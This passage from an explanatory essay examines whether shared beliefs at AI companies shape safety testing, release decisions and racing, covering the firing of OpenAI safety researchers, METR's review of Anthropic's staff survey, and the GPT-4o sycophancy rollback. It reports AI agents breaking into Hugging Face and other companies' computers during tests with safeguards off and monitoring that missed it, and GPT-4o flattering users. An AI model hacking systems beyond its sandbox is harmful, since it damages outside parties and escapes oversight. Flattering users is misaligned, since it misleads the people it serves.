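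Forlini suggests that the lack of detail may have helped others to speak, since they would not feel obliged to produce proof either. Omitting detail may also have been prudent, because an employee who publishes specific evidence risks being accused of leaking. Within a month, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers over its rules for handling sensitive information.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

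All three had voiced alarm in public. thezvi collected some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni had put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and Wang had warned about speeding towards recursive self-improvement. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Korbak says his managers told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and denies sharing company secrets. Wang says she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox for work, and says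 she could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI disputes the three researchers' account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found a breach beyond anything the three had described. They denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of model designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, partly in disappearing messages. In September the security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones.

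Outsiders cannot settle this. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* says that the accusations of leaking now seem false, and guesses that OpenAI was angry about a leak and fired people "in the vicinity". But the post urges staff to organise against their employers, and it doesn't give the evidence. OpenAI's record also counts against it, because in April 2024 it fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak of what he called a harmless brainstorming document. In OpenAI's favour, it had let Korbak criticise it publicly, and a company has to be able to protect its designs.

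The firings may discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right. If nobody knows exactly what the three did wrong, a cautious colleague can only be safe by avoiding outside safety groups altogether. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight committees, the three asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with such groups. thezvi observed that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the firings. Their silence could be self-censorship, but they might also be silent because lawyers had told them not to discuss a personnel matter.

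### When the doubters leave

One can read this history as refuting the charge of groupthink. Employees have criticised their companies in national newspapers, and Hubinger kept his job after announcing that his employer had no plan for its central problem. Staff joke that they have lost count of the open letters they have signed, which would not happen at a company with an illusion of unanimity. Groupthink seems a poor description of Anthropic in particular on the question of whether AI is dangerous.

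Each public resignation can also be read as the loss of a dissenter. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "voice", complaining in the hope of improving an organisation, from "exit", leaving it. He noticed that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave, so the organisation loses the members who would have complained the loudest. Departures can then cause more departures. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, left OpenAI citing a change in its culture after several important colleagues had gone, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

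David Robinson, who resigned around the time of the October firings, is an example of the experience a company can lose when staff who disagree leave. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted by Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he criticised a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to learn from fields such as nuclear power and aviation, where mistakes must be prevented rather than fixed afterwards. OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

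Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but found this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. Even when staff are not afraid to speak, a company can leave nobody enough time between launches to act on what they say.

Other departures do not clearly support either reading. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", which could refer to colleagues, deadlines or money. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it had put advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026).

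It is uncertain whether exits have made the remaining staff think more alike, because nobody outside the companies has measured their opinions before and after. In an online discussion, one OpenAI employee wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that most of those who left over it had felt sidelined or unhappy. But OpenAI still had critics two years after the departures of 2024, including Steele, Balesni, Korbak, Wang and Robinson. The same employee thought that most colleagues have no strong beliefs about where the technology is going. If so, much of the silence inside AI companies comes from indifference rather than fear or groupthink.

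### Responsible people, irresponsible company

A company can also take risks that almost all of its staff oppose. Suppose ten engineers can start a training run, and all of them think it is reckless. An engineer who refuses alone will lose their job and delay the run by perhaps a week, until a colleague takes over. So each of them goes along with it, although they could have stopped the run if all ten had refused. This coordination problem can arise without any preference falsification, even if the engineers know exactly what the others think.

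Ordinary management can make this worse, even if nobody plans it. Managers may tell only a small team about a risk, hire people who rarely object, or give doubters so few resources that they leave. Many employees would say they stay because a careful company with money and influence can reduce the danger, for example by showing rivals that a safeguard is cheap. That may be true of one company, but people at several competing companies believe it of their own, and they cannot all work for the most responsible one.

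The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims to solve the coordination problem and help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. When Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced it two days after Coxon resigned, she asked people still in their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Astral Codex Ten argues that this leverage is considerable, because a company can hardly replace a dozen top AI researchers at once. Staff at two rivals could agree to refuse the same dangerous project, so that neither company feared the other would build it first, although Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead, according to the post.

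Collective protest has sometimes worked. Andrias recalls in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that in 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work, but by 1 May Google had agreed to do some.

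## How do shared views affect testing and release?

Before a frontier developer releases a model, its staff choose which dangers to test for, run the tests and interpret the results, and then someone senior approves the release. Shared assumptions can affect each of these steps. Staff won't write a test for a danger that none of them has thought of, and people who expect a model to be harmless may question an alarming result while accepting a reassuring one. Employees who object to a release can change it only if their objection reaches the decision-makers in time.

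Deadlines and poor measurements can cause the same mistakes as like-mindedness. Like-mindedness is to blame for a bad release only if a group with more varied opinions would have decided differently with the same tests and deadline.

### Which dangers count?

The companies' safety frameworks overlap a great deal. The table covers OpenAI's framework as revised in April 2025, Google DeepMind's as revised in September 2025, and the dangers Anthropic assessed in its August *Risk Report* (2026).

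| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Help with cyberattacks | Not a main category | Yes | Yes |
| Automating AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that works against its developer | Yes | Under study | Yes |
| Manipulating people on a large scale | No | Dropped in 2025 | Added in 2025 |
| Discrimination, loss of privacy, emotional dependence | No | No | No |

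Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report covers only autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. The harms in the last row don't trigger the special precautions in the frameworks, though the companies have other rules and tests for some of them.

OpenAI's framework covers a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When OpenAI applied these criteria in 2025, it removed persuasion from the framework and left it to the company's usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies had much the same evidence about manipulation but made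 opposite decisions, so they were not simply copying each other.

Critics such as Jack Stilgoe and Timnit Gebru complain that the industry attends to imagined catastrophes and neglects harms already under way, and the frameworks fit that complaint. A threshold of thousands of deaths makes it easy to overlook a product that harms people one at a time. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. If the model's mishandling of these conversations led to the deaths of one in a thousand of those people, about 1,200 would die, but no single incident would look like a catastrophe.

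Defenders of the frameworks can reply that some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. A company can retrain a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it cannot recall a virus. Governments also push companies to focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for such risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The European Union's code of practice names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a White House memorandum and the EU's AI Act both treat AI that develops better AI as a key concern.

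The severity of the listed dangers is a good argument for the list, but the law's agreement with it is weaker support than it looks, because the companies helped to write the law. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. If lawmakers took their list of dangers partly from developers, the law does not independently support the developers' list.

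Meta is a better test of whether fear of extinction produced these lists. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, found in 2025 that Meta's leaders rarely discussed such risks and sometimes ridiculed them. Yet Meta's framework that year covered cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Mark Zuckerberg had said that the focus on bioweapons "makes a lot of sense", although he called deception by AI a longer-term, theoretical risk. So a company doesn't have to share Anthropic's fears to test whether its models could help with weapons. Meta's list left out automated AI research, the category that probably depends most on a belief that superintelligence is near.

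Developers can agree that a danger matters and still guard against it poorly. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a classifier it uses to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

### Testing with the safeguards off

To find out the worst a model can do, testers often switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, and then rely on the sandbox to contain it. OpenAI said that it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring did not flag what they were doing. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports both admissions. It also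 reports a warning from Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, that models inside the companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use the models.

Two rival developers trusted their sandboxes too much at about the same time. These errors could be correlated, since the companies hire from the same pool and many of their staff see misuse by customers as the main danger. But anyone who wants to measure a model's full hacking ability has to remove its safeguards, whatever they believe about AI. A security engineer from outside the field might also have removed them, but built a stronger sandbox.

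Developers also had to decide what the incidents meant. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its own incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence that Claude had misaligned goals. It later retreated from this claim. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, included the letter in a list of grievances he published in the autumn, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better. A misconfigured sandbox explains how a model was able to reach another company's computers, but not why the model attacked them once it could. People who had spent years training Claude to behave well may have found misconfiguration an easier explanation to accept, but so would a company that simply wanted to calm Congress.

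Anthropic has since published figures on monitoring its agents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitoring system checked each action before it happened. The system blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or about 21,000 in a month for a billion decisions.

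### Sixteen colleagues

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The fear is that AI able to do research unaided could help develop weapons, or even more powerful AI, faster than anyone could prepare for them. Anthropic used AI research as its early warning for other fields because its staff understand that field best. It argued that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the risk from automated research in any field was low.

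Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that they no longer provided useful evidence on the question, according to the system card, the technical document that accompanied the model (quoted by lifearchitect (2026) in *The Memo*). One test measured how much a model could speed up a piece of code. SmarterX reports that Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of human work, and that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

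The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people answered "unlikely", and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five individually and then reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It explained that the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

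METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that this was not quite true. One of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, though Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR wrote that an accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in the system card, so it is unlikely that it was trying to hide disagreement.

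METR had more serious doubts about what the answers could show. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40%, which few people would call very low, would choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. METR also doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately, because its own trial had found that programmers badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. It especially doubted the judgment of staff who had spent little time with the model.

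METR also thought Anthropic had asked about too narrow a danger. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, the research would not be fully automated, but AI might still progress far faster than before. METR thought automation was likely to become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, such as biology, but Anthropic had not made an explicit case for this, and METR wanted one.

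METR classed the problems that sound most like groupthink as minor. The survey had a small sample of sixteen people, and if the correlation between their errors was 0.5, their answers gave only about as much information as two independent opinions. The survey's title named ASL-4, the safety level it would help to rule in or out, at which Anthropic's policy called for stronger protections. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might have encouraged people to understate what the model could do.

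Anthropic also checked only the answers that implied more risk. This can distort a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose four of the 16 really think the model may be good enough and 12 do not, and a quarter of each group misread the question and give the wrong answer. Three of the four and three of the 12 will then answer "likely", which makes six. If the company contacts those six, the three who misread the question will correct themselves, and the count will fall to three. The right number is four, and the company would have found the fourth person if it had also contacted those who answered "unlikely".

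People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR raised this possibility but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people strongly. It had read summaries of the follow-ups, but not the messages themselves. An anonymous survey would have removed the pressure, but it would also have kept Anthropic from clearing up real misunderstandings.

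METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. Anthropic's later figures also support this conclusion. On the company's own index, reported by Business Today, Claude led less than 1% of its AI research and development in February, rising to 26% by August. The conclusion was therefore probably right about Opus 4.6 but would soon have been wrong about its successors.

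The phrase "that we don't expect to see" is the best evidence that a shared assumption affected the survey, but critics usually attribute a different assumption to AI developers, which is that AI will soon automate AI research. People who believe this should be quick to see signs of it, whereas METR worried that the survey made the model look weaker than it was. A wish to release the model, or a reasonable belief that it was not ready to replace anyone, explains the wording better than the San Francisco consensus does.

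Weak measurement explains even more, because a company full of sceptics would also have run out of useful tests. Sceptics might have written a better survey, though. METR suggested more respondents, neutral wording, and an option for chances below 1%, none of which is difficult. Time pressure is also a plausible explanation for the survey's flaws, because surveying 16 colleagues is quick, but METR's review contains no evidence about deadlines.

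### Just under two

By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the new threshold is reached when AI has sped up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Before reaching that point, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development.

In the public version of its August risk report, which covers models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was making research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report,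 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing an investigation by some of her colleagues, went further and read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

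The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates. When a policy requires a yes or a no, people have a lot of freedom in how they interpret evidence this imprecise. A cautious company could have treated "plausibly above two" as a yes.

Groupthink is a poor explanation of the August wording, because the private report included its writers' doubts, but these didn't reach the public. Anthropic may have left them out to protect commercial secrets, or because it thought its central estimate was the fairest thing to publish. An outsider who read only the public report would still have thought Anthropic's staff more confident and more united than they were. In the autumn, staff still had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

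Outsiders can't check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made checking harder, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason, but it would also be convenient for a company that wanted to avoid argument about its conclusions.

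Independent evaluators can also share a mistaken expectation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another outside researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They changed their minds when they saw the data. But if METR's staff had reviewed only the public report, their low expectations might have made them more likely to accept its reassuring wording.

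Staff surveys had not become much more informative by then. In October, employees said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In February, the 16 staff had estimated an average gain of 152%, or about 2.5 times. The October figure came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, where people voted with emoji. Later voters can see earlier votes, so a few enthusiastic answers can influence the rest. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's actual rate of progress had roughly doubled.

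### Who approves, and on what assumption?

McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, the executive in charge of the policy that governs these decisions. A co-founder knows the models and has the authority to stop a release, but is also likely to share the company's founding beliefs and owns a lot of its shares. thezvi notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in how the company is run, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not.

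The rules that approvers apply have also become looser. Calvin's list of grievances includes the third version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that a model was safe enough. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Executives who cannot show that a model is safe enough now have to judge whether stopping is wise, and if they are like-minded, their shared beliefs have more influence over that judgment than over a fixed rule. But a fixed rule can be wrong too, especially if the people who wrote it did not foresee what models would be like.

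OpenAI has long defended a more general assumption in favour of release, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases better models gradually so that society can adjust and the company can learn from what goes wrong. Sam Altman made this case to Congress in 2023, and Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* endorses his claim that the approach has helped politicians take AI seriously. Iterative deployment works best when faults are visible, tolerable and easy to reverse. It could fail badly with a model that helps someone make a virus, or with open weights that nobody can withdraw.

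Learning from past releases is also dangerous if staff treat each safe launch as evidence about the next, more capable model. Diane Vaughan described how NASA's engineers reasoned in much the same way about the O-rings before the Challenger disaster. In a companion review of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developers' work, METR (2026) said that it would have been less confident without the model's uneventful months in public use. Those months are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but nobody had that evidence when Anthropic approved the release.

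### An update that felt slightly off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company was unusually frank about how the mistake happened.

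After a model's initial training, developers reward it for good answers so that it learns to give more of them. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the new reward weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

When OpenAI tested the update, the model did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who spent time talking to it said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it. Its leaders decided to release the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the testers' vague unease. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

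The trial with users was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and training had pushed the model too far toward answers people liked. The training and the test had the same bias, so their agreement was very weak evidence that the answers were good. The testers' impressions were valuable because the testers observed the model in a different way.

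OpenAI's testers said what they thought, and nobody seems to have silenced them, but the decision-makers gave their opinions too little weight. Similarly, on the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers raised a worry but lacked the numbers their managers wanted. A shared faith in measurement may have contributed to OpenAI's decision, but that faith is common among engineers everywhere and has little to do with the Bay Area or with beliefs about superintelligence. OpenAI does not blame a deadline in its account, although a company writing about its own mistake might prefer not to mention one.

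The case better supports the critics who say that developers concentrate on the wrong dangers. OpenAI explained that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, whereas sycophancy harms ordinary users. Some OpenAI staff were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on AI, but their work was not yet part of the tests used to decide whether to release a model. A few more decision-makers with a background in mental health might have recognised what the testers were describing.

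Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. That October it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. These changes address the causes of the mistake, but only OpenAI knows how often testers' concerns have since stopped a release.

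Customers may instead press a developer to bring back a fault. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, users complained about its less flattering personality, and the company soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again.

### When shared worry delays a release

Shared beliefs can also make a company more careful. Amodei says that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release one generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, to help them find and fix weaknesses in their software. Amodei thinks the company probably gave up much of its several-month lead over competitors.

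The partners seem to have benefited. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in its Firefox browser and fixed a record 423 security problems in April, according to The Decoder. That total includes problems Mozilla found by other means.

Anthropic's staff talk more about danger than OpenAI's do, which plausibly made them readier to wait. Someone who thought AI was ordinary software would have had less reason to give up the revenue. But even a company with no fear of extinction might hesitate to sell everyone a product that could break into its customers' networks, if only because of the lawsuits. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each sacrifice on his list, and thezvi, who doesn't think they were schemes, believes other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

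It is unclear how much protection the delay gave. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could attack a network from start to finish, but expected this to threaten only weakly protected networks at first. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, reportedly did slightly better than Mythos in similar simulations. If that is right, attackers could get similar capabilities before June. OpenAI also had staff who were worried, but it released its model anyway, so shared worry alone is not enough to predict what a company will do.

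Shared worry can also delay a release that would have done little harm. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to produce disinformation and spam. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, and OpenAI could not have known in advance that it was unnecessary. But if OpenAI would have learned as much by releasing the model sooner, LeCun's complaint that frightened people make poor decisions has at least some basis.

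Restricting a model's release does more to protect outsiders from each other than from the developer, which can still use the model internally. Anthropic's February risk report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR stated that its review did not apply to Mythos Preview. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic already had models of Mythos Preview's class in February. A company whose staff trust themselves more than their customers may see little danger in using a model that it would not sell. According to The Indian Express, the acceleration that METR described in November came from models that Anthropic had built over the previous six months and had not released.

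## Do shared beliefs or competition keep the companies building?

A company that withholds a finished model from customers loses some revenue but can still train the next one. Several heads of AI companies have said the whole field should go slower, yet they keep building. They may believe that building is right or that their rivals leave them no choice. If competition is the cause, filling Anthropic with people who think differently might change very little, but a binding rule for every company might change a lot.

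### The argument for staying in front

The usual justification for building a technology that one fears runs like this:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever we do.
2. The company in the lead will shape how it turns out.
3. We are more careful than our rivals.
4. So we should stay in front.

Executives rarely say this so bluntly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He calls Anthropic's course a "middle way". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says the company wants a "race to the top", in which it shows that careful practices are possible and rivals feel pressure to match them. He denies that it is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

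**Will somebody build it anyway?** If Anthropic closed tomorrow, somebody else would almost certainly still build powerful AI. It is less certain that anyone would do so soon if all the leading companies stopped. The belief that somebody will build it anyway also helps make itself true. In a 2015 email later made public in a lawsuit, Altman told Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year, and people who left it later founded Anthropic and xAI. Each new company made it more likely that somebody would build powerful AI.

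Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic publishing its own in September 2023. OpenAI had the strongest model at the time, so Anthropic influenced its rivals without being in the lead. Amodei concedes that a race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this approach but points out that applicants may say whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

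All this is a stronger reason to be a serious competitor than to be first. Being first would matter far more if self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. The forecast that it could comes from the same set of ideas as the San Francisco consensus.

People at several AI companies believe their own company is the most careful, though at most one can be right. They may measure care differently. OpenAI can point to its gradual releases, Anthropic to the months it withheld Mythos, and Zuckerberg to open weights, so each comes first by its own standard. Staff also see their colleagues' precautions every day, while they learn about rivals mostly from products and scandals. And anyone who thought a rival was more careful could have gone to work there. The claim alone is therefore not a reason to believe it.

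Even a company that really is the most careful should not necessarily race. Suppose it would win 60% of the time, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it wins and 15% if its less careful rival does. The overall risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 15%, or 12%. If the careful company dropped out, the rival would certainly win, but with nobody close behind, it might spend more time on safety and cut its risk to 11%. Dropping out would then make the world safer, but if the rival's risk stayed at 15%, the careful company should stay in the race.

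The numbers are invented, but Amodei and thezvi have a similar disagreement. thezvi thinks Anthropic's racing makes other companies race too, and that the safety practices it spreads are still far from adequate.

### When beliefs matter

A simple game can separate companies' beliefs from their incentives. Two companies each choose to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a company, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about.

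| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We slow down** | 4 for us, 4 for the rival | 0 for us, 3 for the rival |
| **We race** | 3 for us, 0 for the rival | 2 for us, 2 for the rival |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. If we slow down too, our expected payoff is 4*p*. If we race, it is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is greater than 2/3.

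Two companies with the same values and the same opinion of AI could therefore act differently because one trusts its rival more. If each expects the other to race, both race and get 2, although both would prefer 4. Each then sees the other racing and feels vindicated. In this way, an entire industry could keep believing that a race is inevitable, even if nobody silences doubters.

Promises to slow down are of limited help because a company that intends to race also has a reason to make them. It gets 3 if its rival slows down and 2 if its rival races, so it gains if its promise persuades the rival to slow down. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. A promise is better evidence if the company has to give something up to make it, or if outsiders can check that the company keeps it.

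Now suppose a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3. Racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A company would race even if it were certain its rival would slow down, so more trust would not solve the problem.

When a lone racer's payoff, *b*, is less than 4, slowing down is the better choice if *p* is greater than 2/(6 − *b*). If *b* is 3.5, for example, a company has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will slow down too. If *b* is 4 or more, slowing down is never the better choice, however sure the company is.

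The value of *b* rises with the size of the market the winner can expect and with the chance that a lead becomes permanent. It falls if executives think a lone racer might lose control of its AI, since a catastrophe would harm the winner too. So a company with a high p(doom) may be playing a different game from a rival that sees AI as ordinary software. Legal liability and compulsory waiting periods lower *b* for every company, whatever its executives believe.

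Other conditions change how much trust a company needs or has. If a company that slowed down alone could catch up later, its payoff might rise from 0 to 1, and it would then need to be only just over 50% sure that its rival would slow down too. Inspectors inside both companies would raise *p*, and extra rivals lower it. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just short of two-thirds.

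### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic made a promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, that didn't depend on what anyone else did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced this with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The second has more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these alone, but it promised to stay in line with them when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing so.

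The company's main reason was what it called a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. This assumes Anthropic is one of the responsible developers. Anthropic also admitted that this had not yet happened. In terms of the game, it gave up the promise because it thought *p* was low, not because a rival had overtaken it during a pause.

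Some of Anthropic's other reasons had little to do with rivals. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. A company with no competitors would have had the same problem. Anthropic also thought that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it would eventually need, and that Washington had turned against regulation. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

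In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and ask why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Rivals who believed the old promise had a reason to expect restraint from at least one competitor, and that reason is now weaker.

A conditional promise still makes sense when *b* is low, because two companies that each promise to slow down if the other does can both end up with 4. It works badly if the condition covers too many rivals. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, described this as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse.

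### September 2026

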